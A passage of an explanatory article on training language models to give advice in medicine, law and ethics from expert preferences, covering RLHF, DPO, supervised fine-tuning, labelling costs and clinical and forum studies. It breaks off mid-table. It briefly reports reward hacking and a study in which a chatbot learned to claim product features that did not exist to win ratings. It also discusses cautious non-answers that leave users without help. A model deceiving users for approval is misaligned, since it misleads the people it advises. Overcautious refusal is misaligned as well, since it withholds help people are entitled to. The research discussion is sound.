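# Training language models to give specialist advice from expert preferences

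## Advisory questions and how models learn from comparisons

Developers train language models on expert preferences to improve the advice the models give. A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers show several of a model's answers to experts, people with relevant training or professional experience, and record which answers they think are better. They then adjust the model to make answers like those more likely. When developers first used this technique, the raters were mostly contractors and crowd workers rather than experts.

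Many requests to chatbots are for advice. Marketplace (2025) reported that David Deming, an economist who worked on OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use, described "practical guidance" as the biggest use. That category is broad and includes workout plans. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) counted only conversations in which people asked what they themselves should do, and found about 38,000 among 639,000, or 6%. Three-quarters of these were about health, careers, relationships or money.

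### What makes a question advisory

An advisory domain is a field, such as medicine, counselling, law or ethics, in which people ask what they should do. The quality of an answer usually can't be checked mechanically, and the person asking may be unable to judge it.

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often compare an answer with a known solution, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes, but advisory questions lack such a check. Rewarding real outcomes, such as whether a legal brief won, doesn't solve the problem. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how lawyers assess legal work, explains that a strong brief can lose because the facts were bad or the judge was unreceptive, and a weak one can win because the law was on its side.

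The consequences of advice also appear late, often where the person who rated it can't see them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulated a shop in which a chatbot could see a table of product features and the customer could not. They trained the chatbot on ratings given at the end of the conversation, before the customer had experienced the purchase. Satisfaction rose through training while the customer's benefit fell below zero, because the chatbot had learned to claim features that the products lacked. When raters saw a simulated outcome before rating, both satisfaction and benefit rose. The customers and raters in the training runs were themselves language models, and the chatbots were small by current standards, so the size of the effect may not carry over. The mechanism should still apply wherever the adviser knows more than the person who rates the advice.

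Advisory questions also lack context and have several defensible answers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that some tasks may have no single correct preference, and that the same cautious answer may please people where safety is critical and annoy them in casual conversation.

A field can have some of these features without the others, and three cases show how much that matters.

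Any formulary lists the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller for a healthy adult, so a program could check a model's answer against it. But when a daughter asks, "How much can my mother take?", the answer depends on her mother's weight, her liver and whatever else she is taking. The daughter may not know which of these matter, and harm from an overdose can take a day or more to show. Competent pharmacists should largely agree once they have the facts, so the question is advisory mainly because of what the daughter leaves out and cannot judge.

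The same gap is worse in a tenancy dispute. In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 16 undergraduates two minutes with the facts of a real Chinese civil case, then asked them to write to a legal assistant from memory. Students without legal training included 68.1% of the details that experts considered key to the dispute, while law students, writing at similar length, included 86.6%. The sample is tiny, but the difference is unsurprising, since knowing which facts matter is a large part of legal knowledge. When key details were missing, three advanced models told the user so in only 4.2% to 7.3% of cases and went straight to predicting the verdict in 34% to 41%. A court may eventually rule on a tenancy dispute, but the ruling is a slow and limited check on the advice because it reflects the merits of the case more than the quality of the advice.

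Even complete facts and hindsight may not settle a moral dilemma. Two thoughtful people can agree on everything that happened and still disagree about what the person should have done.

So the definition fits individual questions better than it fits whole fields. A developer can automatically check the part of a medical question that can be looked up and use human judgment for the rest, but much less of an ethics question can be checked automatically.

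### A daughter's question

One example will serve throughout. A woman writes that her father has early dementia and wants to go on living alone, and she asks whether she should override his wish. Suppose a model produces three answers.

- **Answer A** puts his autonomy first. He has said what he wants, and she should help him to live that way for as long as he can.
- **Answer B** puts his safety first. The risks will grow, he may not see them, and she should arrange the move now.
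- **Answer C** is cautious. It sets out a few considerations, declines to recommend either course and refers her to a professional.

This case has all of these features. The father is not in the conversation, so the model has only his daughter's account. It will take months to find out whether he falls, or declines after an unwanted move, and nobody will ever see how the other choice would have gone. Anthropic found people telling Claude that they had turned to it because they could not reach or afford a professional. If the daughter is in that position, the referral in answer C is close to no answer, even though it looks like the safe one to prefer. Raters may rank C first or last depending on whether they picture her with a good family doctor.

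### From predicted text to ranked answers

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Pretraining gives it wide knowledge but does not train it to be useful, so it may follow a question with advice, a forum quarrel or more questions. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce those answers word by word. The model then responds in the right format and usually to the point, and learning from comparisons starts from this model.

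The standard method for doing so is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the method was used to train InstructGPT. That model is now of historical interest, but most later work follows the same sequence of steps.

**Sampling.** The SFT model writes several answers (here A, B and C) to the same prompt. The answers differ because language models pick words partly at random.

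**Comparing.** Raters say which answer they prefer. A prompt with two answers, one marked as better, is a preference pair. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine answers at a time, which is efficient because ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs. Lambert explains in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, from a course on RLHF, that people are asked to compare answers because judging is much easier than writing. A nurse who would struggle to write a good reply to the daughter may have no trouble picking the better of two.

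**Fitting a reward model.** Nobody can rate every answer that a model will ever produce, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. To get from "better" and "worse" to numbers, they use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952: the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. If A has score $r_A$ and B has score $r_B$, then

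$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If 7 of 10 raters prefer A to B, the odds are 7 to 3, and the score gap that reproduces those odds is $\ln(7/3)$, about 0.85. An even split gives a gap of 0, and 9 out of 10 gives about 2.2.

In practice the reward model is a neural network, often the SFT model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts its parameters, written $\phi$, to minimise

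$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer that won the comparison, $y_l$ the one that lost, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over all the preference pairs. With a gap of 0 between A and B, the average loss over the ten votes is 0.69. At a gap of 0.85 it reaches its minimum, 0.61. It cannot reach zero, because three raters chose B and no pair of scores can satisfy everyone. The arithmetic is the same whether those three misread the answers or hold a considered view that safety comes first (a difference that matters a great deal later on).

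The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing, and a score has no meaning by itself. Answer A can score much higher than answer B even when both are bad advice. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a textbook chapter, that the chosen answer is often just the better of the available options.

The scores must also fit on a single scale. Suppose that 6 of 10 raters prefer C to A. Odds multiply under Bradley-Terry, so the odds of C over A (1.5) and A over B (2.33) imply odds of $1.5 \times 2.33$, or 3.5 to 1, for C over B. About 78% of raters should then prefer C to B, even if nobody has asked them to compare the two. That may be true, but it could be badly wrong if, for instance, some raters like any answer that takes a position and dislike C for avoiding one. Lambert's lecture lists the ways in which real preferences break the rules that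 justify a single score. They drift, depend on framing, and in complicated cases can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

**Optimising.** The last step trains the language model itself to write answers that score well. Developers look for the model $\pi_\theta$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

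$\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The first term is the model's average score on its own answers. The reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is kept frozen and is normally the SFT model. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The whole second term is called the KL penalty.

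The penalty discourages the model from straying because the reward model is only reliable on text like the text it learned from. Without the penalty, training tends to find odd answers that score high but help nobody, an effect known as reward hacking. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) add in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty also keeps some variety in the answers and stops the model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring one.

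How much variety survives depends on $\beta$, and here the running example is instructive. The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Imagine that the SFT model gives only answers A and B, equally often, and that their scores differ by 0.85. With $\beta = 1$ the trained model gives A 70% of the time, which matches the raters. With $\beta = 0.5$ it gives A 84% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, answer B turns up about once in 4,800 replies. Real training only approximates this optimum, but the direction is right: a 7-to-3 split among raters can become near-unanimity in the model, and the setting that decides it looks like a technical detail.

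The exact solution can't be used directly for training because computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer. Ouyang and colleagues instead used proximal policy optimization (PPO). In each cycle, the model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, the program subtracts the KL penalty from the score, and a small update makes high-scoring answers more likely.

### Direct preference optimization

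Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the exact solution also works backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for A and B. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores, and the term cancels. What remains is a formula for the raters' choices in terms of the language model's own probabilities, and one can fit it to the preference pairs directly. This is direct preference optimization (DPO), and its loss is

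$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log \rho_w - \log \rho_l)\big)\big], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}.$$

The ratio $\rho$ is an answer's current probability divided by its probability at the start of training, with $\rho_w$ for the winning answer and $\rho_l$ for the losing one. The loss falls when the winning answer gains probability relative to the losing one. At the start both ratios are 1, and the formula gives the winner a 50% chance of being preferred. If training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, with $\beta = 0.1$, the implied chance that a rater prefers A rises only to 53%. Each update gives more weight to pairs that the model still has in the wrong order.

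DPO removes the separate reward model and the need to generate new answers during training. It therefore needs less compute, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that it also makes training steadier. It still relies on the raters, the reference model, the Bradley-Terry assumption and $\beta$. If the ten votes on the daughter's question go in as ten pairs, DPO and RLHF have the same ideal solution, which tends to give nearly all the probability to the answer the majority preferred.

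However, DPO learns only from the comparison pairs in its dataset. A reward model can score answers that no rater has seen, including those the language model starts to write partway through training. For this reason, *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an openly documented training recipe from Amazon, uses reinforcement learning against a reward model instead of DPO.

### How developers collect comparisons now

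InstructGPT's data came from one small team. It consisted of about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for comparisons and 31,000 for the reinforcement step, which needs no human labels. Today a company usually buys comparisons from a specialist vendor. According to Lambert's chapter, a smaller contract costs around $500,000 and runs for six weeks. The buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions, data arrives in weekly batches, and the buyer expects to throw out much of the early material. Ideally, raters compare answers from the current version of the model being trained, since another model's answers have different patterns and faults. Raters mark their preference on a scale from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, and developers commonly reduce this to a winner and a loser before training.

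Little of this is public. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented recent example, a dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA. It has 40,476 samples, with three to five raters for each and more than 6,400 raters in all. Raters had to justify each choice in a sentence or two and could search the web but not consult a language model. They needed a relevant degree to rate science questions and work experience to rate programming questions. The dataset excludes samples on which raters differed widely, on the grounds that the task was too subjective or that someone had missed something. That may be reasonable for general chat, but it could exclude examples like the daughter's question.

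Many developers now skip new human labels. Chang and colleagues used an existing open reward model in the last of eight training stages, after those for mathematics, coding and tool use, because a learned reward is the easiest kind to exploit. This stage still raised the model's win rate against a fixed opponent from 83% to 89% on hard open-ended prompts and from 39% to 53% on creative writing, according to an LLM judge (a language model that grades answers in place of a person). They also tried the more varied prompts in HelpSteer3 but stopped using them because the reward model could not score the answers reliably and the language model got worse at scientific reasoning. Advisory work could face the same problem, since its difficult prompts are the ones that matter.

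Anthropic's work on personal guidance describes a training step that used no human comparisons. The company generated fictional relationship problems, had Claude write two answers to each, and had another copy of Claude grade how well the answers followed the company's written principles. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, flattered or over-agreed with users half as often as its predecessor in relationship conversations, though Anthropic says it cannot attribute the change specifically to this training.

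DPO spread well beyond the large laboratories. OpenAI offered it to customers as a service, let them set $\beta$ between 0 and 2, and advised them to run SFT on the preferred answers first. OpenAI is now winding down the service, and existing customers can start training jobs only until January 2027.

### When the raters are specialists

The formulas stay the same when doctors or lawyers replace general raters, but the supply of labels changes. *Active Domain Knowledge Acquisition with 100-Dollar Budget* (2025), a biomedical study, sets the cost of a doctor's time at five times that of a junior researcher's, based on typical salaries. Yang and colleagues recruited 51 practising lawyers, who made 1,530 pairwise judgments and a similar number of ratings against set criteria. They value the 242 hours of work at about $48,500, counting lawyers from large firms at $1,000 an hour and the others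 at $125.

The lawyers took a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison. At that speed, one judgment costs between $4 and $32. Having three lawyers judge each pair in a dataset the size of HelpSteer3-Preference would take about 3,900 hours and cost between $490,000 and $3.9 million. These are low estimates, because slow judgments pull the average above the median. A large company could pay this once, but could not easily pay it again for every specialty and every new version of a model, as comparing the current model's own answers would require.

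Two minutes is also suspiciously little time to compare two legal documents. Yang and colleagues allowed up to 20 minutes, and they concede that the speed may partly reflect shortcuts such as favouring the longer text. A specialist who checks the cited cases or looks up a drug interaction will take much longer, but paying experts only for their first impressions would be poor value.

Because experts are scarce, developers tend to use them as supervisors. In *ProMedical*, Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a medical preference dataset of around 50,000 examples. A language model drafted the scoring criteria for each question, medical professionals corrected them in batches of 500, and another model applied them. Its judgments matched the experts' 93.2% of the time. Licensed physicians annotated every item only in the 795-sample test set.

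The other change is in what developers want a label to represent. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT reflected the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), a philosophical analysis, distinguishes raters who extend the designers' own judgment to new cases from raters who supply independent evidence. Designers can overrule the first kind whenever they disagree, but overruling the second kind means ignoring evidence from people chosen for what they know. Expert raters are the second kind. When a geriatrician prefers response A to response B, the developer hopes to capture something about good practice in dementia care, for example that an early diagnosis does not by itself take away a person's capacity to decide where to live.

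The label may not capture the expert's reasoning. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters' responses often express no settled preference. Even a considered choice enters the training data only as a mark beside answer A. The geriatrician may have chosen A with the father's legal capacity in mind, while a colleague may have chosen it for its kinder tone. A reward model can distinguish these reasons only if other comparisons happen to pair a kind answer with one that gets capacity right.

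## Curated answers versus expert comparisons as training data

If the geriatrician wrote her own reply to the daughter, it would include her reasons. A demonstration is a reply that the model should learn to copy. A curated dataset consists of demonstrations that someone has selected or checked for quality, and developers train on it with SFT.

Her time is limited, so a developer has to decide how to divide it between writing answers and comparing them. For the daughter's question, the two kinds of record might look like this.

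| | Demonstration | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The daughter's question | The daughter's question |
| Text | "Early dementia does not by itself end your father's right to decide where he lives. Ask his doctor whether he can understand and weigh this particular risk. If he can, the choice is his, and we can talk about making the house safer..." | Answers A and B in full, both from the model |
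| What the expert adds | Every word | The mark "A is better" |
| Effect of training | This text becomes more likely | A becomes more likely relative to B |

### What each kind of training rewards

The SFT loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta\big(y^*_t \mid x,\; y^*_{<t}\big)\Big],$$

where $y^*$ is the expert's answer to prompt $x$, $y^*_t$ is its $t$-th word (strictly a token, which can be part of a word), and $y^*_{<t}$ is everything before that word. At each point the model has the prompt and the expert's text so far, and the loss falls as the model gives more probability to the word the expert wrote next.

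Training on curated answers gives every word the same weight in the loss. Suppose the geriatrician's answer is 300 words long and the model gives each word a probability of 0.5, for a loss of about 208. The most important word in the answer may be the "not" in "does not by itself end your father's right to decide". If training raises the probability of that word to 0.9, the loss falls by 0.59, or less than 0.3%. Learning her turns of phrase can reduce the loss far more.

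SFT also does not use answer B. It makes B less likely only because probabilities must add up to one, and it does the same to good answers that the geriatrician happened not to write. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two whole answers, so a pair that differs mainly in that "not" concentrates training on the difference. But this means the loss can improve even when the model becomes less likely to write the good answer, for example if the probability of A halves while that of B falls to a tenth of its value.

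### Imitating a philosopher

The best-known test of pure imitation used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser fine-tuned it on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) describes how they put ten philosophical questions to both Dennett and the model, and kept four of the model's answers to each question without picking out the best. Then 425 participants tried to identify Dennett's answer among the five. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The 25 experts on his work were right 51% of the time, well below the 80% the researchers had predicted.

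Strasser (2023), in *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated Large Language Models*, adds that readers of philosophy blogs scored 48% and ordinary participants did little better than chance. A plagiarism checker found 5% overlap between the model's output and the comparison texts, and a search for matching strings found only stock phrases of analytic philosophy, so the model was not reciting.

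SFT can teach a model an expert's voice and typical moves well enough to fool people who know that expert's work. This has some value in an adviser, but participants only had to identify Dennett's answer, not judge which answer was best. Some of the model's answers badly misstated his views, including one about animal suffering. Even an accurate answer would show only what Dennett thought, and he could have been wrong.

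A model trained on curated answers can learn to sound like an expert while still giving wrong advice, which makes its errors harder for a layperson to notice. For example, a model trained on a geriatrician's letters might tell a patient's daughter, in a warm and practised tone, that a dementia diagnosis ends her father's right to choose. She may not know the law well enough to see that this is wrong. Expert comparisons are attractive because a geriatrician who compares that letter with a plainer, correct one should catch the error.

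The argument for expert comparisons has three premises, each partly true: judging an answer is easier than writing one, a model's errors are best corrected on its own answers, and a ranking conveys degrees of quality.

### Is judging easier than writing?

Experts can compare two answers faster than they can write one. The lawyers in JudgmentBench took two minutes to compare a pair, which is too little time to draft a legal document. The quality of a comparison depends on how much the answers differ.

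*AdvisorQA* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected 10,350 requests for advice from LifeProTips, a Reddit forum where users vote replies up or down. When people were shown two replies from the same thread, they picked the one with more votes 83% of the time if the pair was the top and last replies, and 67% if it was the top two. Guessing would give 50%. Some of the choices that went against the votes probably reflect real disagreement rather than difficulty, because the forum's users were split too, with top replies averaging 71 upvotes and second-placed replies 32.

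Comparisons between answers of similar quality matter more as models improve, since a strong model rarely produces one good answer and one terrible one. Such comparisons can be hard even for experts. The Dennett experts knew his work very well and still failed to identify his real answers half the time.

Judging answers saves much less effort over writing them when the rater has to check facts. If answer A contains a false statement about who can overrule a patient, the geriatrician has to know the rule or look it up, just as she would when writing. Judging is easier when the fault is evident from reading the answer, such as a missing warning, a cold tone or a question the model should have asked.

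### Learning from the model's own answers

During supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model always continues from the expert's text. In use, it continues from its own text, including any mistakes, and it never learns from demonstrations how to recover from them. Comparisons usually involve answers the model wrote, so experts can correct the mistakes it makes. Researchers call such data on-policy because it comes from the current version of the model (the "policy").

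The best evidence concerns forgetting, the loss of old abilities during new training. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a small language model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, once with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and once with reinforcement learning. As performance on the new task rose, reinforcement learning left scores on unrelated tests almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them.

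Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in that it trains on the model's own answers and makes bad ones less likely. To find out which difference affects forgetting, they tested all four combinations on the chemistry task. Models trained on their own answers forgot little, with or without bad examples, while models trained on outside answers forgot more, and adding bad examples did not reduce the forgetting. One of the methods that used outside answers was SimPO, a close relative of DPO that compares good and bad answers.

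Learning what to avoid did not protect the model's old abilities here, which weakens the usual explanation for why comparisons help. It may still be useful for other reasons. A developer who buys expert comparisons of another model's answers and trains on them with DPO should expect to lose the protection seen here.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same pattern in models from two families, with up to 8 billion parameters, on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic. SFT on correct answers that the model had written before training still caused forgetting, but collecting new answers at the start of each pass through the data was enough to reduce it substantially. The KL penalty had little effect on forgetting in most of their runs.

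Their explanation starts from what each method penalises. SFT penalises the model for giving low probability to anything the expert writes, so the model has to spread its probability over all of the expert's text. Reinforcement learning penalises the model for producing answers that score badly, so it can change only the relevant part of its behaviour. In a simplified simulation, one peak of probability stood for old knowledge and another for the new task. By the time the model had learned the new task, it had lost 0.12 of its overlap with the old peak under SFT, while reinforcement learning had left the old peak largely intact. When the model could form only a single peak, it forgot slightly less with SFT than with reinforcement learning. Real language models are surely closer to the case with several peaks.

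*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows mathematically, for a very simple classifier, that SFT can damage what the model learned earlier even when every example is correct, because it also fits the style of the examples. A model trained on the geriatrician's letters would learn the rhythm of her sentences as well as her medical knowledge.

None of this requires comparisons, though. In one of Shenfeld and colleagues' methods, the model wrote answers, a program discarded the wrong ones, and the model trained on the rest with the ordinary SFT loss. This method did about as well as full reinforcement learning. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) also used a plain SFT loss, to shorten a model's reasoning. Training on freshly sampled answers made the reasoning much shorter and kept it accurate, whereas training on a fixed dataset shortened it only modestly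 and reduced accuracy substantially. For advice, this suggests a cheap alternative in which the geriatrician only accepts or rejects the model's replies and developers train on those she accepts.

### Does SFT memorise?

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) makes a related claim, that SFT memorises its examples while reinforcement learning finds rules that carry over to new cases. It compared the two on card-game arithmetic and street navigation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) highlights the starkest result, in which researchers trained models to navigate with absolute directions and tested them with relative ones, such as "left". Reinforcement learning raised accuracy per step from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT cut it to 1.3%.

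Newer work suggests that the comparison was unfair to SFT. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that reinforcement learning typically trains on several attempts at each question, while SFT trains on one answer. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on these from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct answer per question did worse, but SFT with as many attempts as reinforcement learning had used, about 138,000, matched it. When 90% of the attempts came from the reinforcement-trained version of the same model and 10% from a larger model, SFT did better than reinforcement learning.

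Larger datasets contained more of the rare ways to solve a problem, and Hou and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to these. The result supports SFT as a method, but having experts write all the data is still impractical because no clinic will write 138,000 replies. The best data also consisted mostly of attempts by a model that had already been through reinforcement learning. Most of these attempts had wrong final answers. Training on them still helped in mathematics, perhaps because the intermediate steps were often sound, but it would be reckless to assume the same of medical advice.

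These experiments on forgetting and generalisation all used tasks that a program can check. They are good evidence about how the two kinds of training change a model, but weaker evidence about what happens when the training signal is a geriatrician's opinion.

### Does a ranking convey degrees of quality?

A demonstration shows one good answer but not how much worse another would be. A ranking of A over C over B contains more information, and a model can learn some of it. Kim and colleagues trained reward models on the forum's votes, using either pairs of replies or longer rankings. The reward model trained on pairs picked the top reply over the second 52.5% of the time, barely better than chance. Training on rankings of five replies raised this to 57.5%, but using every reply in the thread lowered it to 56.5%, apparently because votes near the bottom are mostly noise.

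Transferring the reward model's ranking to the language model is harder. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, checked how often models trained with RLHF or DPO gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. On a standard dataset, four well-known models of the time did so in 40% to 42% of cases, or 53% to 54% after adjusting for length. For most of them, perfect training would have raised the figure above 90%.

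Much of this comes from the starting model. In the earlier calculation, a 7-to-3 vote for A with $\beta = 0.1$ multiplied the starting model's odds of A over B by about 4,800. The starting model's probabilities for two texts can differ by more than that, because each is a product of hundreds of word probabilities. If the starting model was 10,000 times more likely to write B than A, B remains about twice as likely even after perfect training. In practice, Chen, Malladi and colleagues found that DPO rarely reversed an order that the starting model had wrong.

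The measure is strange because it depends on the probabilities a model assigns to exact wordings, and users never see those probabilities. Chen, Malladi and colleagues do not recommend it as a measure of quality, and a model can improve its advice without ranking old examples correctly. They also found that SFT on the preferred answers alone barely changed how the model ranked the answers, unsurprisingly, since that training never includes the rejected ones. Comparisons carry information about relative quality that demonstrations lack, but a model may learn only part of it.

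### When every answer is bad

Suppose the geriatrician reads answers A, B and C and dislikes all of them. A and B both take a side without asking whether the father understands the risk, and C avoids the question. She can still rank them, and the model will learn to produce the least bad one. But she wants a fourth answer, D, which begins with his capacity to make this decision and then proposes a trial at home with a date to review it.

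If the model writes something like D once in a million replies, she'll almost certainly never see one. Even a reward model that scored D highly would leave it rare. Suppose D scores 3 points above the others, which under Bradley-Terry means that about 95% of raters would prefer it, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The ideal solution multiplies D's odds by $e^{6}$, or about 400, so D would still turn up only about once in 2,500 replies. As Shenfeld and colleagues explain, reinforcement learning shifts probability among answers the model already has some chance of writing. This protects old abilities but also makes new behaviour hard to reach.

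A written answer solves this problem directly, because the geriatrician writes D and SFT raises its probability, however low it was before. This is the strongest reason to keep paying experts to write answers. It applies most where models are weakest, such as on rare conditions, recent changes in the law, or ways of counselling that hardly appear in the pretraining data.

Written answers can also be too advanced for the model being trained. Hou and colleagues found that SFT generalised better when they left out questions that the model had never solved during reinforcement learning, even though this made the dataset smaller. They suggest that training a model to copy solutions far beyond its ability may harm its performance. So a developer should check that such demonstrations also improve the model's answers to related questions that the expert didn't answer.

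### Clinical tasks

The most direct medical comparison is by Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*. They took two small open models, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion, trained each with SFT, and then trained the best SFT version further with DPO. There were four kinds of task:

- **Classification.** Decide whether a short case describes a urinary tract infection or only white cells in the urine. GPT-4 wrote the cases and three physicians corrected them.
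- **Clinical reasoning.** Answer open-ended versions of medical licensing questions about diagnosis and treatment.
- **Summaries.** Reduce a synthetic hospital discharge note to two or three sentences.
- **Triage.** Decide whether a patient's message is urgent, and whether a physician or a medical assistant should reply. A physician labelled real messages from Stanford clinics.

The table gives each model's score before training, after SFT, and after SFT followed by DPO. F1 runs from 0 to 1, and both missed cases and false alarms lower it.

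| Task and measure | Training examples | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (F1) | 300 | 0.63 → 0.98 → 0.95 | 0.73 → 0.97 → 0.97 |
| Clinical reasoning (accuracy) | 4,095 | 7% → 28% → 36% | 22% → 33% → 40% |
| Summaries (1 to 5) | 4,500 | 4.11 → 4.21 → 4.34 | 3.93 → 3.98 → 4.08 |
| Triage, who replies (F1) | 1,300 | 0.55 → 0.58 → 0.74 | 0.49 → 0.52 or 0.58 → 0.66 |
| Triage, urgency (F1) | 1,300 | 0.81 → 0.79 → 0.91 | 0.88 → 0.87 → 0.85 |

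(The paper gives two different figures for Mistral's second triage score.)

SFT alone was enough for classification, where a clear rule settles every case, and DPO added nothing. On clinical reasoning, SFT helped a great deal and DPO added a further 7 or 8 points. On triage, SFT made no significant difference, but DPO then produced large gains in three of the four results and none for Mistral on urgency. The summaries improved slightly at each step, though GPT-4 both wrote the model summaries and graded the results. DPO took roughly two to four times as much computing time as SFT.

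Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT strengthens simple word associations, while contrasting good and bad answers lets a model recognise subtler patterns. They did not test this, but the triage result supports part of it. Each triage decision has only two options, so once a physician has labelled a message "urgent", the rejected answer can only be "nonurgent". DPO therefore added no medical information that SFT had lacked, yet Llama 3's score on urgency rose from 0.79 to 0.91. More training probably doesn't explain the gain, because the researchers set the length of each run by finding where errors stopped falling. Showing the model that the wrong answer was wrong seems to have helped by itself.

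No expert compared two answers in the study, although it is often relevant to arguments about expert comparisons. The rejected answers were wrong labels, randomly chosen wrong options from the exam, or summaries by an older model. The study shows that contrasting good answers with rejected ones helps small models on tasks with a right answer. The daughter's question has no list of wrong options, so someone would have to decide what the bad answer is.

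### Advice from a forum

AdvisorQA is closer to the daughter's question, although its preferences come from forum users instead of experts. Kim and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models on the forum's replies with SFT, and then continued with either PPO or DPO. They scored helpfulness with the reward model trained on rankings of five replies, and harmlessness with a separate classifier. About 14% of the training threads came from a sister forum that permits only unethical tips. The researchers included these to test whether a model could become more helpful without becoming more harmful.

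SFT made both models more helpful and more harmful. PPO further increased both helpfulness and harmfulness, while DPO raised helpfulness and undid most of the added harmfulness. The human judgments are more informative than the reward model's scores, because PPO trained against that same reward model. Compared with the SFT model's advice, people preferred the DPO model's 72% of the time and the PPO model's 69%. GPT-4 favoured DPO more clearly, preferring the DPO model's advice 82% of the time and the PPO model's 63%.

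A plausible cause of PPO's decline is that it optimised for the practical and inventive advice the forum's voters had rewarded. Kim and colleagues looked at cases where the reward model and GPT-4 disagreed about which reply was better, and asked annotators why the winning reply had won. The annotators cited ethics 2% of the time when the reward model had been right and 20% of the time when GPT-4 had been right.

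DPO's recovery is harder to explain. Kim and colleagues attribute it to the larger share of safe threads in the data, but the SFT model trained on the same threads got worse. Nobody had marked the unethical replies as bad, and in the unethical threads the most popular unethical tip counted as the preferred answer. Comparisons teach a model to avoid harm only if the raters penalise it, and raters with professional duties would presumably do so more than an anonymous forum does.

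### Moving to a new field

Experts are scarce, so developers would like comparisons in one specialty to improve advice in another. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, tested several methods for this on two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. In one test, the models learned to summarise Reddit posts and then summarised news articles. In the other, they learned from a forum for engineers and then answered questions about cooking. A language model judged each output against a human-written one.

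These summary results come from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained only on Reddit data. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt.

| Method | Wins on Reddit posts | Wins on news articles |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 45% | 16% |
| SFT | 60% | 36% |
| DPO | 90% | 58% |
| PPO | 44% | 60% |
| GRPO | 63% | 59% |

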